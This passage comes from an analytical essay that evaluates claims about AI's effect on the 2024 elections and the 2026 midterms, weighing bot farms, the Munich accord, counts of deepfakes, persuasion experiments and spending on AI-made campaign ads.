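The Justice Department searched 968 accounts and seized the two internet domains behind them. X, which had already suspended many of the accounts, then removed the rest. The department gave four examples of posts, all from October and November 2023. They were about Russia's war in Ukraine or Putin's view of history, and none contained instructions on how, when or whether to vote. In one, a supposed resident of Minneapolis shared a video of Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts. Another was a reply to a candidate for federal office,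 with a video of Putin justifying the war.

The advisory states that most of the accounts the bots followed had more than 100,000 followers. Latkowski and Schiller misread this and wrote that some of the bots themselves had that many. Any new account can follow popular ones, so the figure doesn't show how many people will read the bots' posts. Courthouse News made the same mistake as the recap, but The Record reported the figure correctly.

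The only audience figure on record comes from Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, which reports that the account that posted the video about gifts had 23 followers and that the FBI did not specify how far the other accounts reached. One account out of 968 is too few to generalise from, and others may have done much better. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* adds that Meta and OpenAI had found similar Russian efforts mostly unable to attract large audiences, though both companies had reason to report that their defences were working. The evidence shows that the operators could create hundreds of fake people, but not that many real people listened to them, so "to significant effect" has no basis.

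The errors about Slovakia and Meliorator both exaggerate what AI achieved. Correcting them strengthens Aspen Digital's main verdict and weakens its objection to "the dog that didn't bark". That objection then rests mostly on the harm to people like Farhana.

### The Munich accord

In the recap, Latkowski and Schiller also credited collaboration and early intervention with helping things go fairly well. They wrote that these had played "a critical role" in raising awareness and limiting some of the harm, and that technology companies had acted "with the encouragement of Aspen and others". Their example was the accord that 20 companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024.

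The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and X. They promised to work towards seven goals: preventing deceptive AI election content, marking where content came from, detecting fakes, responding to them, evaluating their own efforts, informing the public and making society more resilient. The New Republic's *Stop Overhyping AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024) cites critics who objected that the accord had no clear mechanism for accountability or enforcement.

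Several companies took steps that match the goals. Tuquero reports that Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, TikTok began to label some AI content automatically, and OpenAI barred campaigns from using its services. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Panellists at a Harvard Ash Center event (2024) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had directed political questions to authoritative sources, though outside testers had earlier found that OpenAI's referrals were missing.

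The safeguards had gaps. PolitiFact found that Meta's AI readily produced pictures that could support the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Blocking images of candidates doesn't stop pictures like these, which don't need to show a candidate. It is also hard to know how much of the companies' work was due to the accord, because Meta had published its plans for the 2024 elections in November 2023 and OpenAI had announced its own in January 2024, before anybody signed in Munich.

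Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credits AI companies and public policy with helping to protect the elections, and Schiff told Tuquero much the same. But a quiet year could mean either that the safeguards worked or that few people tried anything. Some US states restricted political deepfakes and others did not, which allows a rough comparison. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* found no clear evidence that unlabelled deepfakes were less common where the law restricted them. This comparison tests laws, not company promises, and with so few deepfakes it could easily miss a modest benefit. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about crediting safeguards.

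Aspen Digital's share of the credit is even harder to establish. Its staff may have encouraged some companies when they interviewed people from the technology industry before the launch, but its briefing for technology professionals came two months after the companies signed. Latkowski and Schiller cited no signatory who mentioned Aspen. The companies also had their own reasons to sign. The New Republic points to antitrust suits and growing distrust in both parties. The phrase "and others" makes the claim hard to dispute, since somebody certainly encouraged the companies, but it leaves Aspen's part unknown.

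### What single incidents can show

A single case can show that a method works technically and give some idea of what it costs. The New Hampshire case showed that an ordinary person could have the president's voice copied for a dollar. The Slovak clip showed that a fake can appear when the rules make it hardest to answer, and Meliorator showed that software can run hundreds of invented people at once.

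In their recap, Latkowski and Schiller expected more trouble partly because AI content would become cheaper. But the voice already cost only a dollar in January 2024, and no one copied the scheme that year, so price can hardly have been what held people back. The fine may have deterred some. Others didn't need AI, which "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters", as Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero. The prediction that campaigns would experiment more looks sounder, at least for ordinary campaigning rather than deception. According to Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "democracy"*, candidates have reported spending about $300,000 in the 2026 cycle on Daisychain, an AI text-messaging tool for Democrats, compared with about $50,000 in 2024.

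The four incidents cannot show how common misuse was. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, count 72 countries in which people could vote that year. Four cases, one of them from 2023, are far too few to represent all those countries, and they are not a random sample. Reporters and investigators hear about fakes that are shocking, involve famous people or end up in court, but they seldom hear about a false message in a family chat group. The cases also cannot show whether a fake affected a result, because nobody knows how the same voters would have behaved without it.

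## What counts, experiments and community reports show

In their recap, Latkowski and Schiller reported three research findings about 2024: half of the deepfakes were not deceptive, people can deceive without AI, and demand drives misinformation more than supply does. All three match the conclusions of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Kapoor and Narayanan based the claims about deception on a review of cases, but the claim about demand is an argument about how misinformation spreads, which they did not test against the cases.

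### The 78 cases

WIRED magazine kept a list of known political uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether each of the 78 entries was meant to deceive. A fake of a candidate saying something they never said counted as deceptive. Parodies, openly declared uses such as translating a speech, and wrong answers from chatbots did not. They found 39 cases in each group. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, so 35 of the 74 cases of political communication were deceptive.

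"Half of the deepfakes" is a loose summary of this, because a chatbot that gives a wrong registration deadline isn't producing a deepfake and can mislead voters unintentionally. But many of the other cases look harmless. In 19 of the 22 cases of campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's material. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a voice clone to read out his typed messages at meetings with voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

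For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video on WIRED's list turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. Other forgers simply slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, or cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

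The estimates are convincing for a single fake but less so for fakes in bulk. If a voice actor charges $200 for a recording, 500 recordings that each name a different polling place would cost $100,000, whereas a cloned voice could read all 500 for very little. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the hard part has always been getting misinformation to people, which AI doesn't make cheaper. The New Hampshire robocall fits their argument, since the audio cost only $1 to make but Kramer still needed phone companies to deliver it.

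Their argument about demand is that people look for information that suits their views. A false story about a candidate mostly reaches people who already dislike that candidate, and further false stories compete for the same readers. This would explain why crude fakes do so well. The argument fits attacks on candidates much better than false voting instructions, because people don't look for the wrong polling place but can be sent it in an unsolicited text message.

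### Other counts from 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised that the list was so short, and acknowledged that it might be missing many entries. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, had 133 entries, but it began in September 2023. The two lists don't confirm each other very strongly if both depend on cases that reporters had already noticed.

Other researchers counted different things. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay collected several of their results in *Don't Panic Yet*:

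- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined.
- Garimella and Chauchard examined 1,858 viral messages from a collection of 2 million WhatsApp messages in India. Fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content, or about 1 percent.
- Rahman and colleagues estimated that deepfakes made up 1.9 percent of the content checked by professional fact-checkers in Bangladesh.

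In the United States, the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, found that people used "cheap fakes", meaning misleading media made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

These totals differ mainly because the researchers used different units. The Turing Institute counted each fake once, however many people shared it, while the Indian study measured a share of popular messages. Fact-checkers often choose claims that are spreading or look dangerous, so the Bangladeshi figure isn't a share of everything people saw. Definitions also vary. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Propaganda* that some researchers use "deepfake" only for sexual images made without consent, and others for anything made with generative AI.

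The Indian study is the most useful of these because it measures AI content against a clear total and covers private messaging, where Watts had expected the worst fakes. But it covers only viral messages, so it would miss a false text sent to one neighbourhood. In all the counts, AI made up a small part of the misinformation that many people saw, but the counts don't show how much AI misinformation reached small groups.

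A search for faked faces and voices would also miss some uses of AI. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants, around the two countries' 2024 elections. They had seen few of the deceptive deepfakes they expected, but they described AI being used to reword the same message many times so that the copies looked like the independent opinions of many people. Each copy is ordinary text and may contain no false statement. Interviews cannot show how common this was.

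### The liar's dividend

Counting fakes cannot measure the liar's dividend either, because it involves falsely calling a genuine recording fake. Kapoor and Narayanan called it a real danger but left it out of their analysis. Simon and Altay cite limited evidence from Schiff and colleagues that politicians can benefit from calling real evidence fake. They doubt that AI adds much, since politicians have always denied embarrassing facts and their supporters have often believed them. Investigators can also check a disputed picture against photographs of the same event from other angles.

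At the Columbia forum, Schiller expressed a broader fear that people would stop believing any evidence. A small German experiment gives this some support. After watching a deepfake, participants found all types of media less credible, even when the researchers had told them it was fake. But they saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the doubt lasted. Simon and Altay found no systematic research showing that "it's just AI" had worked widely as a defence. This is weak reassurance, because people who believe a false denial have no reason to count it.

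### Why AI might have mattered so little

Simon and Altay argued in July 2025 that people had overestimated AI's effect on elections, and quoted Clinton's remark at the Columbia forum as an example of the alarm. They doubt each step by which a fake is supposed to change a vote. The voter has to see it among all the other campaign messages and then believe it, which depends more on who shared it than on how realistic it looks. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will persuade more people than a perfect one from a stranger. Finally, the fake has to outweigh party loyalty and personal experience, which were there long before the campaign.

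They also think the attention to AI distracts from larger problems, such as politicians who lie and laws that keep people from voting. This is a fair criticism of much of the public discussion in early 2024, but it applies less to Aspen Digital, which treated voter suppression as a main concern and asked what AI would add to it.

Simon and Altay's argument is strongest on persuasion, but a false message that a polling place has closed doesn't have to overcome party loyalty. Even a committed voter may have no firm belief about which polling places are open. They allow that AI content could have more effect where little other information circulates, which describes fairly well a town without a newspaper or a language community with few news outlets.

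### A weak threat or a good defence

Schiller joined a panel discussion in the weeks before the 2024 election. The announcement from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?*, suggested another explanation for the quiet year: "Perhaps the warnings did their job." Election officials had prepared, and news coverage had made Americans more sceptical of what they saw online.

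A controlled comparison could separate the two explanations. A state could randomly choose half its counties to receive the training and voter warnings from Aspen Digital's checklists, and researchers could record how many false messages voters in every county receive and how many voters act on them. If the threat is weak, few voters will be misled in any county, but if preparation works, more will be misled in the unprepared counties, either because the same messages fool more people there or because attackers avoid the prepared counties. The experiment would not capture the effect of nationwide deterrents, such as the fine for the New Hampshire robocall. Aspen Digital published its advice for everyone, so its own work left no unprepared group to compare.

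The interviews by Daepp and colleagues suggest a third explanation, at least for India. Influencers and consultants there had the tools to deceive voters, but they often made their use of AI obvious because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. Their accounts are limited evidence, since people who make political content for a living will want to describe their work as legitimate. Fear for one's reputation also does little to restrain a foreign operator who works under a false name.

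By the 2026 midterms, the federal government had cut much of its help with election security, and AI tools had improved a great deal over the same two years. A worse result in 2026 would therefore not show which change was responsible.

### What communities reported

In February 2025, Aspen Digital held a second roundtable with civil rights and community organisations, academics and technology companies. According to its write-up, AI had generally had less impact in 2024 than predicted, but many of the communities represented had experienced narrowly targeted voter suppression and misinformation campaigns "supercharged by AI tools".

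Both statements could be true. If a city has 10,000 voters who speak the same minority language, and a false message in that language reaches 2,000 of them, it has reached a fifth of the community, and the community's leaders will rightly call this serious. In a country with 150 million voters, the message has reached about one voter in 75,000. It won't go viral, fact-checkers may never see it, and a national survey will almost certainly miss it.

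The roundtable doesn't show how often this happened, though. The write-up gives no examples, dates or numbers and doesn't identify the communities. Aspen Digital published reflections by five participants with it, but none describes a particular case of AI-assisted suppression. As with the interviews before the launch, several participants may have been describing the same incident.

Knowing whether AI was involved is even harder. Even if a false text message names the right school and uses the right slang, a person who grew up nearby could have written it. "Supercharged" is a claim about what AI added, so it needs a comparison with earlier elections, when people sent such messages without AI.

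A community group could keep useful records by saving each message, noting when it arrived, and asking a random sample of members whether they had received it. Participants said that they often didn't know whom to contact at technology companies and ended up with public affairs staff when they needed the people who build the products. They also complained that contact lapsed between elections. Companies can't count reports they never receive, so the lack of recorded cases is poor evidence that few occurred.

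### Experiments on persuasion

Chatbots can change people's minds in experiments. Simon and Altay cite studies in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, concern about the HPV vaccine and prejudice against undocumented immigrants. In another, people became more favourable to climate action. Simon and Altay don't give the size of these effects or say how long they lasted. None of the four topics was a choice between candidates, and the studies provide no estimate of how many votes chatbots might change.

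The persuasion seems to work largely through facts and arguments. In the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot did not reduce belief in the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme, a conspiracy that really happened. This suggests that it is easier for a chatbot to argue for something true. This offers only partial protection, because a chatbot can select true facts to support a bad conclusion.

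Personalised messages, which had worried Chertoff at Columbia, have been less effective than many people feared. Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but that tailoring them to the reader made no statistically detectable difference. Researchers report much larger effects when they ask people how persuasive they find a message than when they check whether people's opinions have changed, partly because people give high ratings to messages they already agree with.

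Experiments in real campaigns have mostly tested ordinary advertising, and their results suggest that voters are hard to influence. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small differences in turnout. Kalla and Broockman averaged the results of 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, then ran nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

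A conversation may well persuade better than an advertisement, since a chatbot can answer the voter's own objections. But researchers paid people to take part in the chatbot experiments, while a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot without being paid. Suppose 2 percent of voters talk to a chatbot and 3 percent of those change their vote as a result. That is 0.06 percent of votes, or 3,000 in a state with 5 million voters. This could decide a very close race, but only if the effect lasts until election day and the other side's chatbot doesn't win back as many. Chen and colleagues similarly found that AI could match human persuaders when participants had to focus, but that traditional campaign methods were still easier to use on a large scale.

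Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University analyzed two collections of chatbot conversations, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT. Political questions made up between 5 and 18 percent of the queries. Most people wanted facts, such as the date of the election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for. The ChatGPT users had donated their conversations, so they may not be typical. Still, someone who asks when to vote gives a chatbot much less chance to persuade them than a participant in an experiment does.

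### The 2026 midterms

Latkowski and Schiller predicted that the use of AI in elections would grow, and in campaign advertising it did. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026, it had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

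According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the group's staff looked for AI disclaimers, followed up news reports and watched for AI-made visuals in the ads they were already tracking. They called the result an undercount because AI use is often hard to spot and no federal law requires a label. The staff may have searched harder in 2026 than in 2024, but that could hardly explain a more than 2,000-fold rise.

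The $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors spent on ads that contain some AI, so it mostly reflects the price of showing the ads. The AI part may be only a generated handshake in place of stock footage. Total ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI ads made up roughly 2 percent.

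Some of the AI ads were full deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, an ad by the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, Solender (2026) also mentions upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. According to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the AI ads and Democrats for 12 percent. Only 27 percent of the ads disclosed their use of AI.

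This differs from what Aspen Digital had mainly prepared for. The caller in New Hampshire used somebody else's number to hide their identity, but Paxton's campaign released the Talarico video as its own. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise such a video as AI and still absorb the claim in it. Campaigns have made these videos even though voters dislike the practice. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

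Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. The deepfakes did not defeat him, but he might have won by more without them. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and lost heavily across the country, so a simple comparison would make the ads look useless even if they had helped a little. Talarico's side was also behind in ordinary advertising, with only 27 percent of the spending in the race in early October and 33 percent later in the month, so his win is as much evidence that advertising in general has little effect as that AI does.

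The Wesleyan figures cover ads with a sponsor, so they don't show whether anonymous false messages about voting, the kind that worried participants in the February roundtable, became more common in 2026.

Campaigns also began to use AI to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that as this spreads, a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. These conversations resemble the persuasion experiments more than any attack ad does, and they would be fairly easy to study. A campaign could randomly choose which voters its chatbot contacts and then check public records to see who voted. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so the campaign would need a survey to find out whether the chatbot had changed any minds.
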